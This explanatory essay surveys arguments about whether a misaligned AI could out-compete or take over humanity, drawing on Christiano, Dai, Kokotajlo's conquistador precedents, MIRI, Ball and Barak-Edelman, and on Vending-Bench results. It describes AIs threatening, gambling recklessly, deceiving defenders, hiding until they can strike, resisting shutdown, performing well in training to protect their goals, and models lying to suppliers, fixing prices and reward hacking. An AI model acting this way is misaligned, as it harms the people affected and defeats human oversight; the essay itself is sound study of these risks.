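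An AI that wanted paperclips would have a reason to bluff, since carrying out the threat would destroy its own 1%. The threat is most credible from an agent that has committed in advance to carrying it out or does not care whether the world survives. Wei Dai pointed out that some people want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and could build AIs that want the same. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. But the advantage is in destruction rather than bargaining, because half of the world's resources would hardly tempt an agent that wanted nothing to exist.

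An AI that keeps its weapon after a successful threat can come back for another payment. After giving up half, humans would also have lost the majority that protected them. Threatening the AI in return would not help much, but humans could take away the weapon or commit to never paying. Christiano stresses in his conclusion that a majority does not have to copy a minority it can stop. However, the refusal to pay has to hold everywhere, since one frightened government could pay on its own.

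The same indifference also allows an AI to be reckless. Suppose that a dangerous technology triples its user's resources but has a 10% chance of destroying the world. If an AI with 1 unit against humanity's 99 used it and the world survived, the AI would have 3 units out of 102, or 2.9%. Allowing for the chance of ruin, its expected share would be 2.6%, much more than the 1% it started with. If all humans used the technology together and the AI did not, their share would rise only from 99% to 99.7% if the world survived, and their expected share would fall to about 90%.

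So the gamble attracts the AI partly because the AI is small, and would do so even if the AI valued its own survival. A human group of the same size could raise its share just as much, but it would be gambling with the lives of everybody else, whom it presumably cares about. A misaligned AI would not count that loss. Finnveden made the related point that preventing extinction is a public good, so a small group has little incentive to contribute but benefits as much as anyone when larger groups contribute.

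Repeated gambles compound both the gains and the risk. After five lucky gambles of this kind, the AI would have 243 units against humanity's 99, but the world has only a 59% chance of surviving all five. Other agents have strong reason to stop the AI after the first. Christiano thinks recklessness is a minor problem because destroying the world deliberately seems much easier than doing it by accident, so most of the danger comes from agents that are trying to destroy it.

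### Saving everything for the long run

People spend most of their resources on living. Suppose the AI invests all of its 1% of resources in future influence, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, which is 9.9%. The AI's share of the total investment is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, which is roughly nine times its share of resources, even though it is no cleverer than the humans.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. In his view, humans were never going to use the other nine-tenths of their wealth to compete for the long-run future, so the contest starts at 1 against 9.9, and from there humans can copy the AI as before. That is correct if people set aside their tenth once and never spend the money or its earnings. If they keep spending nine-tenths of their income every year, the AI's advantage keeps growing. At a return of 10%, the AI's holdings would grow by 10% a year and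 humanity's by 1%, and the AI would overtake all of humanity in about 54 years.

In the past, economic forces limited how much richer patient savers could become than everyone else. Machines needed workers, so adding machines raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that inequality from capital accumulation alone has tended to correct itself, and that advanced robotics and AI will probably end this correction. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies. The argument is about human investors, and the mechanism has little to do with misalignment as such, since a family trust with no interest in spending could use the same strategy as the AI.

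A majority could cancel this advantage by taxing savers, as Christiano suggested, provided it could find the AI's savings. Dai thought Christiano was still too relaxed, because people might conclude after more thought that they should have cared much more about the long run. By then, even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of the future's value.

The same exception covers preferences about how to get rich. Christiano accepts that an agent with no scruples could pull ahead unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who behaved that way, though how much an agent gains by breaking rules is an empirical question.

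### Simple goals and strong alliances

An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staplers can compromise by specifying how many of each to make. Two groups of humans who do not yet know what they want cannot specify a compromise this way, so if they build something together, they also have to agree on who will control it and how to change their minds. Christiano worries that misaligned AIs could therefore form one large and very efficient coalition, while humans fail to form 99 others that work as well.

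His solution is for people to agree on procedures when they cannot agree on goals. Several groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the pool, so that each keeps the same influence on average. They could postpone the draw for years and use the time to think. They could also share whatever the pool produced, or let members vote to forbid certain uses of it. These arrangements are easier among people who trust the winner not to do something terrible.

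AIs might form closer alliances than humans can. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that two AIs might merge into a single agent with joint goals, where two people would have to trade. But he also sees a disadvantage in simple goals. People want many different things at different times, so they have plenty to exchange. An AI obsessed with paperclips and an AI obsessed with staplers have much less to offer each other.

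Better organisation gives a one-time gain if it only reduces waste, and a compounding gain if it speeds up growth. In both cases, the gain cannot exceed the difference between how well humans organise themselves and how well anyone could. Telling the majority to act together would not remove this advantage, because acting together is what the majority finds difficult. Coordination matters more than Christiano's low estimate suggests, because taxing savers, refusing to give in to blackmail and restricting persuasion all depend on it. If the majority failed to coordinate, the advantages that those measures were supposed to remove would return.

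### Planning on a user's behalf

Dai's worry that an aligned AI would inherit its user's mistakes applies most to a *corrigible* AI, one that accepts correction and lets people shut it down.

Dai compared the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person can see that the program is taking up better positions, but this does not help. To keep up, the person would have to let another program, one that played directly to win, choose every move, and the person's own ideas about how to play would then no longer affect the game.

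Christiano began his reply by arguing that an aligned AI would steal a rival's strategy by using whatever procedure the rival had used to find it. The aligned AI would not have to watch the rival and imitate what it saw. If that works, it does not matter whether the plan is secret or too subtle for a human to follow.

Dai asked how the aligned AI could use the same procedure, since a misaligned AI searches for the best route to a fixed long-term goal, and an AI that follows its user's short-term wishes has no such goal. Christiano answered that it would search for a plan that was good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do at least as well as it would by looking for a plan useful for many different long-term goals. And if the user expected other agents' resources to prove more valuable, the user would think it better for the AI to gather the same ones.

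Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about training. Christiano had described AIs that learn narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai thought these were the final AIs, but Christiano meant them as one step in a longer training process. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, so its user's abilities would not limit it.

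This answer makes the aligned AI more competitive but harder to overrule. Christiano wanted the AI to act on what its user would want after reflection. Dai pointed out that such an AI might decide its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and so resist an actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano replied that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they would not choose it on reflection. But an AI that always defers to the person who can switch it off can again become less competitive because of that person's mistakes, which was Dai's original complaint.

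If Dai is right, the handicap grows with every important decision the aligned AI leaves to a human. Humans could not remove it by agreeing with one another, although they could use their greater resources to restrain the misaligned AI directly. The handicap comes from one way of making AI safe, which is to have it defer to humans. Dai compared this kind of AI with one that correctly understood its user's goals and planned for them with superhuman skill, and that AI would not need to defer. Humans may still prefer the AI that defers, even though it is slower, because they would find it hard to tell whether one that never deferred had understood them correctly.

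### Whether good values can compete

Even if engineers could give an AI good values without any added difficulty, the values themselves might still put it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, treats this as the hardest version of the problem. A rule against lying, for example, would hold an AI back no matter how easily its makers had taught it the rule. Carlsmith has a practical interest in the problem because he works on the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*.

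He first sets aside competition that leaves everyone worse off. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain from an enforceable agreement. But such an agreement doesn't help against a rival that wants the race for its own sake.

Carlsmith imagines a race to settle the galaxies. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants paperclips would behave in much the same way until the end, when each would turn its galaxies into whatever it valued. Both therefore need to have resources left at the end. A *locust-like* agent wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible, so it has no reason to save any. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who had a use for the galaxy would lose too much by copying that, and no deal would persuade the locust to slow down.

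The gain would compound if each captured galaxy helped the locust capture more. Everyone else could cancel it by agreement only if they prevented such agents from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith finds such prevention frightening because it might require control over who could reproduce, build weapons or settle space, and a government with those powers could become tyrannical or merely stagnant. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of it.

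One reader thought he had exaggerated the danger. The reader saw about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them with little effort. A locust that arrived late would then get little, and leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. A counterargument from the discussion was that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack, so defending them would take a lot of resources.

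The same reader worried about *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The reader thought it about 40% likely that agents could trigger it. If they could, someone with very few resources could ruin the future for everybody unless there were policing everywhere. These numbers are guesses about physics and warfare that nobody has been able to test. But the locust's advantage depends on more than its values, since the same values would gain it little in a universe where defence took few resources.

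A questioner at the talk suggested that some of Carlsmith's handicaps might burden bad agents as much as good ones, because a bad agent can also have scruples or fragile things to protect. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems, and it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over good ones. A real misaligned AI would have whatever goals its training gave it, and those might be nothing like a locust's. But he told another questioner that competition could still favour agents that valued power a little more for its own sake, even if none of them began as a full locust.

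Millidge argues that competition can also favour cooperation. Human kindness, fairness and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who fight alone. When a species becomes too successful, others also benefit more from specialising in exploiting its weaknesses, which is partly why no single kind of plankton has taken over the ocean. A power-hungry AI might similarly provoke others to form a coalition against it.

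Millidge thinks agents benefit from cooperating only if they have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and the ability to communicate and to remember who has cheated them. For moral values to develop, agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence in advance. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. Millidge expects AIs that could work this out to still cooperate, but through constant calculation rather than anything like human moral values. Cooperating AIs might also leave out humans, who might have little to offer them once machines did all the useful work.

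The condition about power matters most for a takeover. Millidge notes that being more powerful than any single actor is far less than being more powerful than all of them combined. A coalition can restrain an AI that is stronger than each of its members, unless the AI is stronger than all of them together.

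## Third view: a large enough lead in intelligence outweighs resources

On the third view, what each side owns is a poor guide to who will win. A chess grandmaster can start without a rook and still beat a beginner. Similarly, an agent with a large enough lead in intelligence might take what it lacked from the people who had it, or invent something that made their property useless. The first two views, by contrast, both start from what each side owns and disagree about what its goals add.

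### The case against counting resources

Donald Hobson raised this objection in a reply to Xu and Shulman. In their simple story, the company Alpha has at least a hundred times the resources of Alice, its escaped AI. Hobson thought the comparison relied on three hidden assumptions: that each agent has a definite amount of resources, can add to them only slowly, by reinvesting, and can survive sabotage by agents with far fewer resources.

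Hobson considered all this plainly untrue. Thieves steal money, and saboteurs wreck companies. An asset can also stay in its owner's name while someone else controls how it is used. His most extreme example is the American nuclear arsenal. The AI has no missiles, but one well-crafted message might lead military commanders to fire theirs where the AI wanted, believing the idea was their own. Winning might also depend on being the first to build microscopic machines that copy themselves, which Hobson thought might take only insight and common laboratory equipment.

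Theft and fraud are the stronger examples, because they happen every day and show that a lead in resources is less secure than a simple ratio suggests. The stories about the missiles and the tiny machines assume the power of intelligence that they are supposed to illustrate. The first assumes that a message could get past every safeguard on a launch, and the second assumes that insight can replace most experiments.

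Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Hobson and added that the two sides would have different ways to win. In a conventional war, both armies try to hold territory and destroy enemy troops. But Alpha has to keep a powerful AI both useful and under control, while Alice only has to make that harder. Alice could kill the researchers who know how to make AI safe, break a widely used form of encryption, or cause a global catastrophe that wiped out Alpha's lead along with much else. Alpha could also do things that Alice couldn't, such as ask the government for a missile strike.

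Kokotajlo also doubted that Alpha's money would always be enough. Perhaps no amount would get the copy of Alice inside the company to work fully for Alpha. In that case, he thought Alice would probably win however rich Alpha was, because Alice was more intelligent. Even if Alpha could bear the alignment tax, the tax might include a delay that could make Alpha lose a direct contest.

Another commenter argued that a single total hides how many different things it combines. A thousand tanks and a thousand tonnes of grain may cost the same, but they are useful in different emergencies. The commenter also warned against reasoning from a snapshot. Chess players can judge a position at a glance because they understand chess, but nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligent AI acting in the world.

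### The conquistadors as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo looked for evidence in the campaigns of three Spanish and Portuguese commanders who defeated much larger opponents within about thirty years of one another.

| Commander | Force | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people and a capital of over 200,000 | Took the capital in 1521 |
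| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much bigger than the Aztec one | Captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers, with more support from home | Richer and more populous states around the Indian Ocean | Carried out a plan of 1506 to seize strategic ports by 1513 |

Cortés had no legal authority for his expedition. He fought some peoples on the way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He then took the emperor hostage in the imperial palace. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, later drove out his force, which suffered heavy losses. He returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors,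 and defeated an army of 80,000 to 300,000. The Spanish then broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

Pizarro got close to Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, by promising that he came in peace. Atahualpa had some forty thousand men stationed nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed and captured him, then gave orders to the empire through him.

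Kokotajlo credits these victories partly to technology, such as steel armour, horses and gunpowder, but doesn't think technology was enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

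Kokotajlo suggests that skill in strategy and diplomacy explains the rest of the conquistadors' success. They knew when they could break their word and whom they could persuade to join them. He attributes this skill to experience, since the Portuguese had been capturing ports around Africa for more than a century and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. An AI would have no experience of conquering the world, but he thinks greater intelligence might have the same effect. Even without godlike technology, it could begin as an adviser to one human faction, help that faction win, and end up as the real ruler.

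Historians give less credit to the conquistadors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that many thousands of black and native allies fought alongside the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to the news outlet ICT, Restall also rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost to superior cunning, since they had a written language, skilled diplomats and plenty of experience of hard politics. He attributes their defeat to disease, rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as military resources and strategy in explaining the fall of Tenochtitlán.

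When readers brought up disease, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city. It also struck his native allies, and he still had to fight a gigantic army to get back in. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo suspects that epidemics mattered mainly because they caused chaos that the conquistadors could exploit. At worst, he would have to limit his conclusion to times of disruption, when a tiny group with a moderate advantage can dominate a much larger region.

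He treats the allies as part of the method. The conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, so the fact that other people did most of the fighting explains how a small force won, but the force was still small. This is a reasonable answer for Cortés, whose own men made up only about 1% of his final army. But that army was roughly as big as its opponent, so people who think influence follows resources could say that the whole coalition's resources still decided the battle, and that what needs explaining is how so few people came to direct so many. Hobson's point about assets that work for someone other than their owner fits this case well.

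Afonso's campaign avoids the problem of disease but is a weaker precedent in other ways. He wanted to hold ports, not whole empires, and Kokotajlo accepts that his ships, armour and cannons were probably better than his enemies'. A reader also asked why small, capable groups don't seize weak countries more often today, and suggested, among other reasons, that powerful states would punish them. An AI that tried to copy Cortés might face the same obstacle, because its first victims would have allies.

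The conquistadors also benefited from lying about their intentions and breaking treaties, which a more scrupulous commander of equal ability would have refused to do. The cases therefore show that a small force can sometimes beat a large one, but not how much of its advantage came from skill rather than treachery.

### Speed, copying and unforeseen technology

The best-known supporters of the third view expect a much bigger gap than the one between Cortés and the Aztecs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would not survive a superintelligence built with current methods. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter introduction that the two reviewed, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military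 ones.

According to MIRI, such a system could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists who worked around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI argues for this speed on the grounds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Copying also matters, because people can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow that way, since larger heads would need a wider birth canal, which would make it harder to walk.

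The speed is a conjecture, since an AI needs a vast number of switches to produce one thought. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, an essay from 2026, estimates that current AI models produce text about ten to twenty times faster than a person reads. It describes a hypothetical case in which ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, would together do about 274 years of work in a day. This advantage differs from the one in MIRI's picture because each copy would have only ten days' worth of thinking, so the total helps most with work that the copies can divide among themselves.

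MIRI compares a war against superintelligence to one between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one. The older army might have more soldiers, but it could not plan for aircraft or guided missiles because it would not know they were possible. MIRI concludes that an AI with a large lead in research would win with technology its opponents had not foreseen.

Thinking faster does not speed up everything that research requires. MIRI acknowledges that a car a hundred times faster would not let people buy groceries a hundred times faster, because they would still have to deal with traffic and walk around the shop. Suppose human engineers need ten years to develop a new weapon, nine for thinking and one for tests. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the tests would still take a year, so the whole project would be only about ten times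 faster.

MIRI answers that a clever engineer needs fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day because each test is quick and easy, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because every real test is expensive. To a mind that thought much faster than a human, every test would seem slow, so it would plan and simulate every project as carefully as people do for a space probe. It would probably also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and reproduce much faster than anything on a human scale. In the example of the weapon, cutting the tests from a year to a month would cut the whole project to about a month. But nobody knows how far careful thought can reduce the testing that a truly new technology needs, and most of the disagreement over MIRI's argument is about this question.

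Secrecy would add to the AI's lead. MIRI expects a superintelligent opponent to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. MIRI also expects it to prepare several attacks at once, only one of which would have to work. If ten independent plans each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 89%. However, plans that relied on the same hidden server or deceived official would be less independent, and defenders who discovered one might then find the rest.

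Many people object that the cleverest humans don't run the world. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, answered this in an interview with Greenberg (2026), *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*. In humans, mathematical talent may have little to do with charm, but he saw no reason for this to be true of AI. Developers could train a system to be good at both. A system with general ability could also work on its weaknesses, as Bourgon had seen awkward but clever people do. On this account, intelligence includes persuasion, strategy and manipulation as well as the ability to do well in exams.

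### Whether long-range planning pays

The strongest argument against this view is that greater intelligence may help only so much with strategy. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AIs will far surpass today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that an AI with long-term plans would have an insurmountable advantage over humans with powerful AI assistants.

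Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge its result, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as enriching a country over a generation, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. They imagine two companies that both have AI engineers. A human chief executive with AI advisers runs one, and an AI runs the other. The AI-run company would dominate only if superhuman intelligence helped greatly in setting long-term strategy.

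Critics of this view think a lead in intelligence would help less as plans got longer. A complex weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow's forecast, but loses its advantage as the forecast reaches further ahead. Business and politics also involve many people who are hard to predict. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has worked out every reply, but an equally elaborate plan for the real world might fail as soon as someone did something unexpected.

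Barak and Edelman support this with cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

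They also claim that long-term planning is hard to teach by trial and reward. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. An AI rewarded only for finishing will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would learn very little from the longer task. This claim looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because developers have since used long stretches of trial and reward to make capable models. MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, which plans further ahead than earlier language models and pursues its tasks more tenaciously.

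Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed almost every part of the argument in *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*. Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos makes long-range forecasts useless only for systems that stay within fixed limits, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have no such limit on any scale that matters here, and both have kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that simple rules can predict the steady part of such growth well enough, and that the rest is noise. His reply works for a forecaster, but a strategist wants to change the trend, for example by inventing something, and doesn't have to predict every event along the way to do so.

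The Swedish scores are also weak evidence. As one commenter noted, if success depends on anything besides intelligence, selecting for the other traits lowers the average intelligence of those who succeed. Suppose a company chooses the best of 1,000 candidates by adding up four unrelated traits that matter equally. The winner will typically be only about 1.6 standard deviations above average in each, even though more of any trait would always help. The scores also don't show what an intelligence far outside the human range would achieve.

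Barak and Edelman were equally sceptical about superhuman persuasion, and pointed out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. A commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI might not need long plans. Another commenter argued that if long plans gained it nothing, the AI would make short ones, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and running copies of itself on them. Barak answered that hacking is a well-specified task with results people can check, so the humans' own short-term AIs should excel at it. If he is right, the outcome would depend less on who has the better strategist than on whether computers are easier to attack than to defend.

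The argument also depends on the assistants being loyal. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well during training, because good performance keeps training from changing that goal. Developers who reward only short-term results could therefore end up with an AI that has long-term plans. The human chief executive's advisers might then favour the other company. One commenter suggested that humans with trustworthy advisers might instead beat an equally capable AI acting alone, because other people would be more willing to deal with them.

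### Intelligence without knowledge

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, has a different reason for doubting that intelligence alone brings victory, though Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that Ball thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within twenty years. His 2026 essay *2023* defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, which he argues is different from having the data.

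Ball gives the example of a baby who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000, but is raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that this child would invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles and have to be learned by observation.

Some facts may be impossible to learn early. Ball imagines a dry planet about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no intelligence could predict exactly where every river and lake would be in fifty years faster than the water would settle there. The scientist Stephen Wolfram uses the term *computational irreducibility* for processes that have no shortcut to their result. Ball expects the same difficulty to arise often with cells, ecosystems and economies, so that progress will depend on experiments, which take time and money.

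Other knowledge exists but is hard to obtain. The chipmaker TSMC has secrets that Taiwanese law forbids it to publish. According to Ball, it also has know-how that nobody can write down, because no single employee has all of it. He concludes that a takeover would require too much capital, too many dealings with unpredictable systems, too much hidden knowledge and too many encounters with human oversight. His confidence comes from these four obstacles combined.

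*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, accepts that superintelligence would not be omniscient but argues that he has set the bar too high. An AI would only have to handle complex systems better than its human opponents, who cannot predict them perfectly either. The essay also calls the baby in Greece a poor comparison, because an AI would start with access to much of what humanity has written down. It suggests that many discoveries could be made by connecting published work in distant fields, as Darwin did when he read Malthus on population.

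Spies have often obtained secrets. At least eight people passed information from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to the Soviet Union. In 2025, according to the same essay, TSMC caught nine of its own engineers with over 1,000 photographs of a confidential manufacturing process. These cases count against Ball's point about secrecy more than his point about know-how, since a photograph can record only what somebody has written down or built. But an AI that controlled TSMC's managers would not need to copy the company, because its employees would go on making chips as before.

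A reader of Ball's essay argued that a takeover would require far less ability than his examples did. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development, the AIs win through ordinary politics, industrial construction and biological weapons, without any vastly superhuman ability. The reader agreed with Ball that takeover was unlikely if AI could not do every job in the economy, largely because the AIs could not then look after themselves once humans were gone. But humans already do all those jobs, so doing them cannot require the ability to predict rivers.

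Ball gives good reasons to reject stories in which an AI wins overnight by thought alone, but his reasons are weaker against a slower takeover, in which the AI runs experiments, hires people and learns from its mistakes as companies and governments do. A slower takeover would give defenders more time to notice and respond, so their own AIs would matter more.

### Whose lead it would be

These arguments for the power of intelligence don't depend on the AI having bad goals, so an equally intelligent aligned AI would have the same lead. Bourgon told Greenberg that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Ball's doubts are just as general, since he thinks even a misaligned AI with no special safeguards against it would fail.

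To win this way, a misaligned AI must therefore be well ahead of every aligned AI, not just of unaided humans. MIRI thinks this condition would be met because alignment is so hard that no aligned superintelligence would exist. It believes that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that they are very unlikely to learn how in time with current methods.

Even if developers could build an equally capable aligned AI, it would have to arrive in time. Kokotajlo thinks that in a world full of AIs, most of them under human control, an AI only somewhat better than the others might still take over. If MIRI's figure for speed is right, a misaligned AI with a one-month head start could do more than 800 years of thinking before its rival began. An aligned AI with a hundred times as much hardware could catch up in about seven hours on problems that many copies could divide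 among themselves, but the extra hardware would hardly help if each step had to wait for the last.

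## How much does an agent gain by ignoring rules and scruples?

Two equally intelligent AIs can differ in what they are willing to do. If the less scrupulous one ends up with more influence, the difference is the alignment tax, expressed as a gain from breaking rules instead of a loss from following them. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one follows the rules and earns $80, while the other breaks them and earns $100. The tax is 20%, and the gain from breaking the rules is 25%. A 25% gain could matter if the AI reinvested it for many years, but the company in Xu and Shulman's story has a hundredfold lead over the escaped AI. To close that gap immediately, a lack of scruples would have to multiply the escaped AI's output by a hundred.

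An ideal experiment would give two copies of the same model the same task, with only one of them willing to lie, cheat or break rules. The score would have to measure something the model's owner really wanted. The experiment would also have to last long enough for the victims to notice and react.

Researchers have no reliable way to turn a model's restraint on and off without changing its other traits. Asking a model not to cheat is unreliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at a task, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%. Training changes behaviour more reliably but may also change the model's abilities. Most of the available evidence therefore compares different models,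 which differ in many ways besides their scruples.

An early study that came close to the ideal design was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, published in 2023 by Alexander Pan and colleagues. A language model labelled the scenes for behaviour such as deception, harm to others and attempts to gain power. The researchers let AI agents play for the games' rewards, with and without measures to make them behave better, such as moral instructions in the prompt. They found some tension between scoring well and behaving well, but agents could do reasonably well at both. However, the games' writers had decided what earned a reward, so the results partly reflect how often those writers thought treachery should be rewarded.

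### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, runs a more realistic simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to swindle it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

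Many models have behaved badly in these simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. The table gives average balances from the single-player version and conduct from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
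|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers; denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price-fixing |
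| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; organised a price cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

The two models with the cleanest records are at the top and the bottom of the table, so misconduct cannot be the main difference between rich and poor models. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling persistently or looking for better suppliers. GPT-6 Sol lied and came within 7% of GPT-6 Astra's balance, but it also costs only $104 a run, against Astra's $810. Its lies may have narrowed the gap, or it may simply perform well for its price.

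Comparing successive versions of one model is fairer, but one such comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of scruples on profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying seen in recent Claude models, and less price-fixing, but Opus 4.8 also made much less money than its predecessors. Honesty might explain why it agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. But honesty can't explain why it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, left its machine mostly empty, or rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in each run.

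The amount of thinking also mattered. At its maximum setting, Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it had to keep summarising its records to make room for more, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget things. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, for example when its material contained hidden malicious instructions. A model that is easier to fool would lose more money to swindlers, so most of the fall in profit probably came from lower competence.

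Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 is similarly misleading as a test of whether scruples reduce earnings. Opus 5 joined in price-fixing in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. Opus 5.5 earned 17% less in the single-player version, but its refusal to fix prices can't explain that, because a model playing alone has no rivals to fix prices with. The difference is also smaller than the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

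Individual lies are better evidence of a gain. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. If the model sold each soda for $2, its profit per can would rise from 65 cents to a dollar. Claude World describes a similar case in which Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by posing as a loyal customer who bought only from one supplier. These savings are substantial, but nobody checked what the same suppliers would have charged a buyer who haggled honestly, and GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that honest buyers can do very well.

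The profits of misconduct are harder to keep when the victims can respond. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, describes an Arena game from July 2026 in which three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle to take its rivals' customers, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and soon matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be punished.

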